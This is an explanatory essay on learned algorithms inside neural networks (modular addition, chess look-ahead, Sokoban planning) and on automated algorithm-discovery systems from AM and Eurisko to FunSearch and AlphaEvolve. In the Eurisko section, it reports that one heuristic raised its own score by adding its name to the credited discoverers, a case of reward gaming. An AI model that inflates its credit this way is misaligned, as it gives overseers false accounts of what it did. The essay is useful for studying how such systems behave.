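Researchers have found compact procedures inside several trained networks. The best-understood ones add numbers by rotating around a circle, look ahead in chess, and plan routes for boxes in Sokoban. Each works on new cases of the task its network learned, but none is the general-purpose search that Wentworth predicted, which would accept any goal from a wide class. For arithmetic in language models, researchers have found many narrow rules rather than a compact procedure.

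### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. But the probe might be computing the quantity itself, so researchers compare it with one trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a probe that passes this check doesn't prove that the network uses the information. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of a probe that reads "king safety" from AlphaZero but might be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety. A probe can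 also fail when the network does hold the information, but in a form the probe can't read.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers can set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a slightly different input (patching), or add a vector that pushes the network towards some concept (steering). If the output changes as they predicted, the altered part very likely contributes to the output on those inputs. An intervention doesn't reveal the whole procedure, and it may also damage other processing that depends on the same activations. The strongest accounts therefore also explain the weights, which stay the same for every input.

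### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Experiments often use 113 hours instead of 12, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), for example, networks train on a random 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and are tested on the rest. Typically, a network first memorises the training pairs and does badly on the others. Much later in training, it suddenly gets the others right too, which is called grokking.

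Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, solves the task after grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same procedure in steps:

1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the angles $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine.
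2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct one.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

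The network repeats this for several values of $k$, called frequencies, and adds the scores. With 113 hours and $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. With $k = 20$, the neighbour scores 0.44. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies.

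Nanda and colleagues confirmed the procedure by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies. They also found that the change during training is less sudden than it looks. The network first memorises answers, then gradually builds the general procedure, and finally removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general procedure is present before test results jump, but noise from the memorised answers obscures its output.

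A table of all the answers would take about 89,000 bits, at seven bits per answer, whereas the formula takes a few lines of code. The network's version is longer than the formula because it stores a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 numbers at every frequency. It is also less general, because the modulus is built into those stored values rather than given as an input. Still, this is a clear case of training replacing a memorised table with a rule that covers cases outside the training data.

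Later work shows that the result depends on details of the network and its training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that researchers have obtained qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings, and that simpler one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same basic trigonometric method in an image-generating network that received the numbers as pictures.

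*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime learn a compact procedure, which is to add exponents. For a prime modulus, every number except zero can be written as a power of a single number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. With modulus 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Researchers had suspected a less orderly algorithm because the networks' activations contained every frequency. The paper attributes this disorder to the method of analysis, because only a few frequencies remained when the numbers were sorted by exponent.

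### Looking ahead in chess

Chess has no comparably simple solution. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of Leela Chess Zero's policy networks without the usual search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it chooses a move in one pass. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

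Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. When Jenner and colleagues patched the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move would end, the effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37 per cent on average. They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It contains 4,096 connections between squares, and in over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares was enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 or less. Cutting the other 4,095 together had much less effect. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

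These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that require look-ahead. They also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares alternative continuations, using positions with two about equally good ones. Disrupting a later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to begin the other, which is consistent with weighing both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was barely readable. The same component carried information back from the third move and from later ones, which suggests some reuse, but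 its importance depended heavily on which moves ended on the same square and on whether checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when a network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead still worked in these positions according to all of Jenner and colleagues' tests, though the effects were somewhat smaller. But the final layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent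 of these puzzles. The same kind of steering raised the success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

The search that produces Leela's training data would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move in the puzzles the network gets wrong. The network's mistake therefore comes from a preference that is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. Leela seems to combine limited look-ahead with many learned preferences, and either can determine its move.

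### Planning routes in Sokoban

The clearest example of a learned planning procedure comes from a Sokoban-playing network with a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights repeatedly and carries its activations from one move to the next. It has three layers and about 1.3 million weights, and it runs through the layers three times before each move. It learns from rewards alone, with no built-in search or model of the game, yet it solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move.

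In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and longer alternatives replace blocked ones. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem at once. The routes become more accurate when the network gets extra time.

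To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's activations to favour the long one. When the route was for the agent itself, it solved 90 to 99 per cent of the levels by the long route, depending on which layer they altered. When the route was for a box, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent of the levels. When they used random vectors instead, the success rate was about 30 per cent for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

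In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with about 90 per cent accuracy. They also studied why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most circles start in the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps before its first move eliminated about 75 per cent of these early circles. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time to develop its plan.

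In a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure in the weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number generally means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Small groups of weights then do the planning:

- They extend a route by one square in its current direction or, with less strength, around a corner.
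- They put negative values at obstacles and pass these back along the route, which erases its last steps and lets an alternative develop.
- They make competing routes suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

Clearing the values that the 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they trained independently.

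This procedure extends to larger problems, within limits. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, and its final stage accepts no other size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a simpler one that works on any board. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. On levels consisting of one long zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 on, however long it waited. In the 2025 study, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4 to keep long routes stable, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. The rule for extending a route was evidently general enough for a board with 16 times the area, but the original weights were too weak.

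The target positions are part of the input, so the network can plan for any arrangement of them. But the kind of goal never changes, and these experiments give no evidence that the network could plan for a different kind, such as keeping all the boxes away from the walls.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. This stretches the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network does choose between plans, but it compares them by a measure only loosely related to its training reward. The strength of a route doesn't measure its length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

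### Narrow rules and unreliable search

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) found no such compact procedure in language models answering simple arithmetic questions, where one might expect it. It found many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this with the algorithms in game-playing networks.

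In an invented example, a network adds 47 and 38 using two such rules. One favours answers in the eighties because both numbers are near 40, and the other favours answers ending in 5 because the last digits are 7 and 8. Together they single out 85, although neither rule carries a digit. Column addition takes a few lines of code and works for numbers of any length, whereas a collection of such rules needs new ones for each new range of numbers.

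Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. With the right mix of training examples, the transformers learned a compact method. For each point, they record which others are reachable, and each layer combines these records to cover longer distances. If every layer doubles the distance, ten layers can link points about 1,000 steps apart. Transformers can therefore represent an efficient search, but training found one less often as the graphs grew, and neither using larger networks nor letting the model write out its steps solved the problem.

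### Which conditions favour a reusable procedure?

| Network | How it repeats a step | Main procedure | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition transformer | Separate weights in each layer | Rotation at a few frequencies | Unseen pairs, same modulus |
| Leela's policy network | Separate weights in each layer | Look-ahead mixed with learned preferences | Unseen positions, with weak traces of the seventh move |
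| Sokoban network | Same weights, many times | Extending and pruning routes | Some larger boards, after modification |
| Language models doing arithmetic | Separate weights within one pass | Many narrow rules | Depends on the patterns learned |
| Graph-search transformers | Separate weights in each layer | Merging sets of reachable points | Harder to learn as graphs grow |

Varied training probably helps networks learn general rules, as Wentworth expected, but it doesn't fully explain which networks learn them. The Sokoban network trained on levels from a set of 900,000, and Leela trained on an enormous number of self-play games. The modular addition networks trained on only a few thousand examples and still learned a general rule, because one exact rule covers every case. Language models train on more varied data than any of these networks, yet their arithmetic relies on narrow rules.

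Recurrence is more clearly connected to description length because it lets a network reuse its weights. The Sokoban network stores the rule for extending a route once and applies it at every square on every pass. Adding layers to a transformer allows more steps but doesn't let it reuse weights. *Searching for Search* points out that each repetition within a single prediction may therefore need its own weights, which would make the procedure longer to describe.

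A transformer that writes out intermediate steps reuses its weights for each step, so it could add long numbers one column at a time even if it handles each column with narrow rules. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this kind of written reasoning on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did unusually well on a shift of 13, by far the most common on the Internet, which suggests memorisation. It also did better on small shifts, which take fewer steps, than on most larger ones. This suggests that it also used an unreliable step-by-step procedure.

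Sandmann and colleagues describe the language model in a system trained specifically to reason as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Training rewards the chains that reach a correct answer, so the model learns from the results of its own search, much as Leela does. Bush and colleagues liken DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to correct itself in its written steps, to their own agent, which revises its plans. The similarity is in behaviour, and a written correction doesn't show what the network computes between words. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal, and Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether learned preferences override correct solutions in mathematical reasoning.

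### Can planning consist of heuristics?

The Sokoban network plans routes by combining narrow rules, such as "If a route enters this square from the left, continue it to the right." No single part of the network does the planning. This partly supports the view of some researchers who think that neural networks contain only heuristics, and that planning consists of many heuristics working together. But the rules also work on layouts that the network has never seen, and together they produce long routes that were never stored.

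One can describe any computation as a collection of small rules. A chess engine is a collection of logic gates, but it still searches. So the claim that a network is a bag of heuristics is testable only if it limits how the rules combine or predicts where they fail. If the rules cover separate cases, performance should depend on how common a case was in training, and the description should grow with the range of problems. If the network applies a few rules repeatedly, performance should depend more on the number of steps. GPT-4's results on ciphers show both patterns. Even the effect of small shifts might come from a rule that moves a letter forward one place, which the model can apply only a few times in a row.

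By this standard, the Sokoban procedure is both a set of heuristics and a compact planner. It fails on a 16 by 16 zigzag because the route is too long for it, regardless of what the individual squares look like.

### Recognising an unfamiliar search

Most tests for search assume that researchers know what it looks like. *Searching for Search* warns that a learned search may work quite differently from A* and minimax, which generate candidates and score them. It might start from constraints, as Wentworth's shopper with the full calendar does. A chess player, for example, may look for threats that any good plan has to meet. A network that did the same might never represent a list of complete plans, so a test that looks for candidates and scores could miss its search.

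The Sokoban studies show how much findings can depend on the method. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time didn't match the amount of work A* needed on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. A year later, they examined the same network's weights and found routes competing by strength. This strength served as a rough value for each route, which the earlier probes had missed.

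*Searching for Search* suggests a different test: looking for a separate part of the network that supplies the goal to a general-purpose search. Researchers could then replace the goal and check whether the rest of the network plans for the new one. The interventions in Leela and the Sokoban network changed moves, routes and preferences, but none gave either network a new kind of goal.

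## Do programs that search for algorithms find short, general ones?

Programs that search for algorithms have found some very short ones that outperform hand-designed ones, including an optimiser with a two-line update rule and a one-line formula for placing jobs in Google's data centres. These results often carry over to larger problems of the same kind, but less reliably to other kinds. People also did a lot to make the algorithms short, by choosing the programming language, limiting what the search could change and tidying up the output.

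### When the best candidate must be simple

There is a general argument that the best solution to a simply stated problem has a short description. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, consider a finite set $X$ of candidates of size $n$ and a function $f$ that scores them. A program can list all the candidates, score each one, sort them by score and print the one at rank $r$. This gives

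$$K(x_r|n) \le K(X|n) + K(f|n) + K(r|n) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. If the set and the scoring function both have short descriptions, so does the winner, because rank 1 takes almost no bits to specify. The same is true of the worst candidate, so a short description alone is no sign of quality.

Suppose the candidates are all programs of up to 10,000 bits, and the score is the number of random lists a program sorts within a time limit. The winner may be 10,000 bits of tangled code, but once the test is fixed, "the highest-scoring program of at most 10,000 bits" describes it completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the short program that prints it has to test about $2^{10{,}001}$ candidates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a short program that anyone could use.

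The argument also fails when the scoring function contains a lot of information. Dingle and Hutter give the example of assigning 100 people to 100 jobs, using a table of how well each person suits each job. If the table is random, the best assignment typically takes about 525 bits to describe, as much as any other assignment. A score based on a large collection of photographs or text is also complex, and the best program for it may have to contain some of that information. But a complex score can still have a simple optimum. For example, if every pair of switches earns a positive reward when both are on, turning them all on is best, whatever the sizes of the rewards.

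Dingle and Hutter also suggest sampling each candidate $x$ with a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, which favours simple ones. If a 1,000-bit solution has a 30-bit description, this takes about a billion samples on average, up to a constant factor, while uniform sampling takes about $10^{301}$. If the solution is complex, this method does only slightly worse than uniform sampling. Their count leaves out the computation needed to produce the samples, and no program can sample from this distribution exactly because $K$ is uncomputable. Replacing $K$ with Levin complexity gives a randomised version of universal search.

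Because there are few simple candidates, the best solutions to two simple problems are much more likely to coincide than two random choices would be. This gives some reason to expect a method found on one problem to help with another, but a weak one, since the best solution for $f$ is the worst possible for $-f$.

### When to keep searching

A search program also has to decide which lines of inquiry to continue. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when past compression progress predicts further progress. As in minimum description length, they split a description into a model and the data given the model. Each bit added to the model usually shortens the description of the data by only one bit, so the total length stays the same, as it would if the model were copying the data. When the total length drops, the model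 has captured a new regularity.

Suppose the last drop came at a model size of $m$ bits, and the search has now reached $t$ bits without another. For data of $n$ bits, the probability of any further drop is

$$2^{-(t-m) + O(\log n)}$$

so prospects fall exponentially with the length of the stagnation. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. The correction term is large, however. For a million bits of data, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so a stagnation of ten bits may mean very little.

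The forecast also depends on the prior. Expected progress is much higher if the data are the output of randomly drawn programs than if the data are typed at random. With 100 bits of possible compression left, it is about 2,500 times as high. Under a prior that also penalises running time, expected progress is close to zero.

These theorems concern running times far beyond what any physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems. The largest test covered about 2.3 billion programs, each limited to 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the more time had passed since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The penalty for running time mattered less than in the theory.

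They accept that a long record of discoveries may be a better guide in structured subjects such as biology. Doug Lenat drew nearly the opposite practical lesson in the early 1980s. He argued that a researcher who drops a topic as soon as progress levels off will only ever make superficial discoveries, because fields often stagnate between bursts of progress. He built his program to stay with a topic for a while.

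### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's first discovery program, AM, looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, says it started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for proposing and judging new ones. One heuristic takes any operation on two things of the same kind and tries it on two copies of one thing, which turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. Another looks at what produces extreme results. Applied to divisors, it picks out the primes, which are the numbers with exactly two.

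In its longest run, which lasted a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of which Lenat judged reasonable. It arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After that it made little further progress. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say this was because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

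Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore searched for heuristics as well as concepts. At first this hardly worked, and Lenat explains why in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, and made new ones by changing that code slightly. Such changes often turned one sensible mathematical concept into another. When Lenat applied the same changes to heuristics written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless. He had to design a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes would usually make sense.

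AM's success was therefore partly due to its language, in which many good concepts were separated by only small changes. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts that a discovery program needs this close match between form and meaning, and notes that AM did not fulfil its apparent promise. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna doubted the reports themselves, arguing in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that Lenat's published descriptions didn't make clear how the program had produced its discoveries.

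Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat first added 146 concepts about the game by hand, about 70 pages in total. The program then used 1,300 hours of computing time to simulate battles and draw rules from the results. Most human players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 tournament.

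Every 12 hours or so, Lenat deleted Eurisko's rules that he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and the program, and said that neither could have won alone. He also said that Eurisko had found loopholes, not fundamental principles of fleet design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

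One of Eurisko's rules was both short and fairly general: almost any design setting should be close to, but not at, the most extreme value allowed. When the organisers changed the game for 1982, many of the old designs became illegal or useless, but this rule helped Eurisko design a ship that had a key role in its new fleet. The rule transferred to a changed version of the same game, but not to any less similar task.

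The results in mathematics were more modest. Lenat and two colleagues had themselves condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into the 50 that Eurisko started with. In about 500 hours, Eurisko found 200 concepts worth keeping, including 11 useful heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Another new heuristic quickly got almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

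For decades, outsiders had little chance to check how much AM and Eurisko had done by themselves. The web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the files turned up in public archives after Lenat's death and reports that a user has run Eurisko again with almost no changes.

### Evolving learning algorithms

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, started with much less built-in knowledge. It evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from empty programs, using only basic mathematical operations such as adding, multiplying and drawing random numbers. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

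The search program rediscovered linear models and small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Its best algorithm told pairs of image classes apart with 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network, and it also outperformed that network on other image collections. The researchers had to simplify the evolved code to understand it.

The training tasks strongly influenced which algorithms evolved. When examples were scarce, the evolved algorithms added noise, which helps prevent memorisation. When training had to be fast, they used a learning rate that decreases over time. Both are well-known general techniques, but each appeared in response to a particular difficulty the researchers had set.

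Lion, an optimiser that Xiangning Chen and colleagues described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), is probably the best example of a short result in practical use. An optimiser decides how to change a network's weights $\theta$ given the gradient $g$. Lion also keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients. Leaving out a standard term that shrinks the weights, its rule is

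$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g)$$

$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.99. Because of the sign function, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. The standard optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages, so Lion needs less memory.

Lion improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and reduced the computation needed to train others. The rule therefore transfers far beyond the small tasks used in the search. Its advantage was larger with big batches of examples, but there was no significant difference on some large language and image-text tasks.

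The evolutionary search started from a version of Adam. The researchers selected among promising candidates by testing them on progressively larger tasks, because many that did well on small ones failed to scale. They got the two lines by removing redundant statements from the winning program by hand.

### A language model inside the loop

Random changes to code usually break it. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), lets a language model propose the changes:

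1. People write a program with one function left open, and an evaluator that scores the result.
2. The system puts a few high-scoring versions of the function into a prompt and asks the model for a better one.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and discards it if it fails or takes too long.
4. The rest go into a database with their scores, and the loop repeats, often for millions of proposals.

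The database has several separate populations, and the system periodically replaces the weakest ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

Searching for programs can be much easier than searching for the objects they produce. Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, estimate that only about one in $10^{655{,}980}$ random 410-page books would consist entirely of English words. They recommend looking for short programs that take a long time to run, because anything a short, fast program can print is trivial. They also argue that language models are a creative dead end because they imitate their training data. That may be true of a model alone, but FunSearch found something new by combining a model with an evaluator.

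FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three on a line. This grid has three positions along each dimension, for a total of 6,561 points. The program FunSearch found gives each point a priority, and a fixed routine adds points in that order, skipping any that would put three on a line. Only four of 140 runs found a 512-point set.

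The program, a few dozen lines long, does not clearly compress the set it generates. The whole set can be written in 6,561 bits, one per grid point, while a program of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits before compression. The code was valuable mainly because people could read it. In related problems, the researchers noticed a symmetry in a program that FunSearch had found, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got better results.

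FunSearch's work on bin packing is a better test of generality. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a replacement on problems with 5,000 items. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, in per cent:

| Items | Best fit | FunSearch |
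|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The evolved rule works even better on problems 20 times as large, but the item sizes in all three rows come from the same distribution. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart tested such rules on a wide range of bin-packing problems. Most of the rules that language models had written did not generalise well, while simple existing rules did. A rule's success on larger problems is therefore poor evidence that it will work on other kinds of problems.

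AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models and can change whole programs. One of its results is a formula for choosing which machine in a data centre should run a job. If the job needs a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing power and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processing power and half of its memory. It scores about −10 if the job would take 90 per cent of the processing power and 10 per cent of the memory, because most of the memory would be left idle with little processing power to use it. According to Google, the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The formula is very short, and Google tested it on workloads that the search had not used, but the search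 evolved it for Google's own machines and jobs.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The new method can be applied recursively to larger matrices, so it is general in a way that the cap set is not. For $n \times n$ matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about $n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method. In theory, the number grows more slowly with some other methods. The new method is a table of coefficients, and AlphaEvolve evolved a much longer numerical search program to find it.

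Asking a search for general programs can help it find them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Sometimes they asked for one good object, and sometimes for a program that would work at every size. For general programs, they often got better results by showing the system good solutions only for small sizes. More data made it easier to improve the score without finding the underlying pattern.

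### Heuristics for automated planners

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp used a simpler procedure in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025). They didn't evolve anything. For each planning domain, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, they gave a language model:

- a formal description of the domain and some example tasks;
- relevant parts of the planner's code;
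- example heuristics from other domains.

They asked for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal, and repeated the request 25 times. They ran each function on a set of training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used it on new and often much larger tasks.

A heuristic of this kind can use facts that a general rule misses. In one standard domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. Under the delete relaxation, one spanner can tighten every nut and the worker can always go back, so the estimate can't detect that the worker has left too many spanners behind. A few lines of code can detect this by counting the usable spanners that the worker is carrying or can still reach, and rejecting the state if there are fewer spanners than loose nuts.

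The planner used greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal and ignores the number of steps already taken. This search doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, so the estimates didn't have to be admissible (never too high). The search can recover from a wrong estimate, whereas a single wrong step can ruin a plan that a language model writes directly. Planning with the generated heuristics solved many more test tasks than asking the models for plans.

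They also solved more tasks than the standard general-purpose heuristics, including the delete-relaxation estimate from FF, and those from the best model were competitive with the strongest methods that learn a heuristic for each domain. The planner was written in unoptimised Python, while the rival planners used fast C++ code, so the gain must have come from better guidance rather than a faster implementation.

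Each heuristic covers every task in its domain, but a new domain needs a new heuristic. As with LLM-PV, each heuristic is short, but the method that produces it includes a very large language model. The model replaces Prieditis's short catalogue of simplifications and handles cases without anyone having to anticipate them.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Some searches for algorithms don't produce code. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a rule that tells an agent how to learn from rewards (*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, *Nature*, 2025). Traditional rules are short. In Q-learning, for example, an agent estimates the long-term value of each action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

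Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network they call a meta-network. The agent produces a policy and several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. The meta-network receives these outputs and the rewards over a stretch of experience, and returns targets for the outputs. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

An outer loop improves the meta-network while many agents learn at once in different games. It calculates how a small change in the meta-network's weights would have affected the rewards the agents later obtained, then changes the weights in the direction that increases those rewards. The meta-network receives only the agent's outputs and rewards, not the images on the screen, so the same rule can train agents in games that look quite different.

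The rule trained on 57 Atari games outperformed every existing rule on those games. Its average over the middle half of the results was 13.86 times the human score. It also outperformed existing rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used to discover it. Another version, trained on 103 games and other environments, did even better on several unfamiliar tasks. More varied training therefore made the rule more general, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument about varied tasks.

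But the rule is a trained network whose weights take millions of bits, while Q-learning's rule fits on one line. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unnamed predictions anticipate important events such as large rewards, but they didn't reduce the rule to an equation.

In an earlier search, John Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved equations for the error that an agent minimises (*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2021). One of the best adds a tenth of the estimated value of the chosen action to the usual squared error, which discourages overestimates. The search used small control tasks and simple grid worlds, and the equation also did well on some Atari games. The two experiments differ too much in scale to show that the meta-network's rule had to be long. Nobody knows whether the meta-network contains a compact rule that a better search could find, or whether its advantage depends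 on many small adjustments.

### Faster code and new methods

A program can become much faster without using a new method. DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) removed one instruction from a routine that sorts three items. Its new routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The number of comparisons still grew at the same rate as lists got longer. AlphaEvolve sped up a key calculation in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent, also mainly by improving how existing mathematics runs on particular chips.

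This distinction matters for the research agents of 2026, which plan experiments, edit code and run it with little supervision. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic treats faster training code as one sign that AI is speeding up AI research. The company gives its Claude models a working program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. It measured an average speed-up of about three times for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and well over ten times for later models. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

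These are large gains, but the score measures only how fast one program runs. An agent can raise it by removing wasted work, combining operations or using the processor's memory better. A method that trains any network with fewer examples would be a different kind of discovery, and a speed-up figure alone doesn't show which kind an agent has made.

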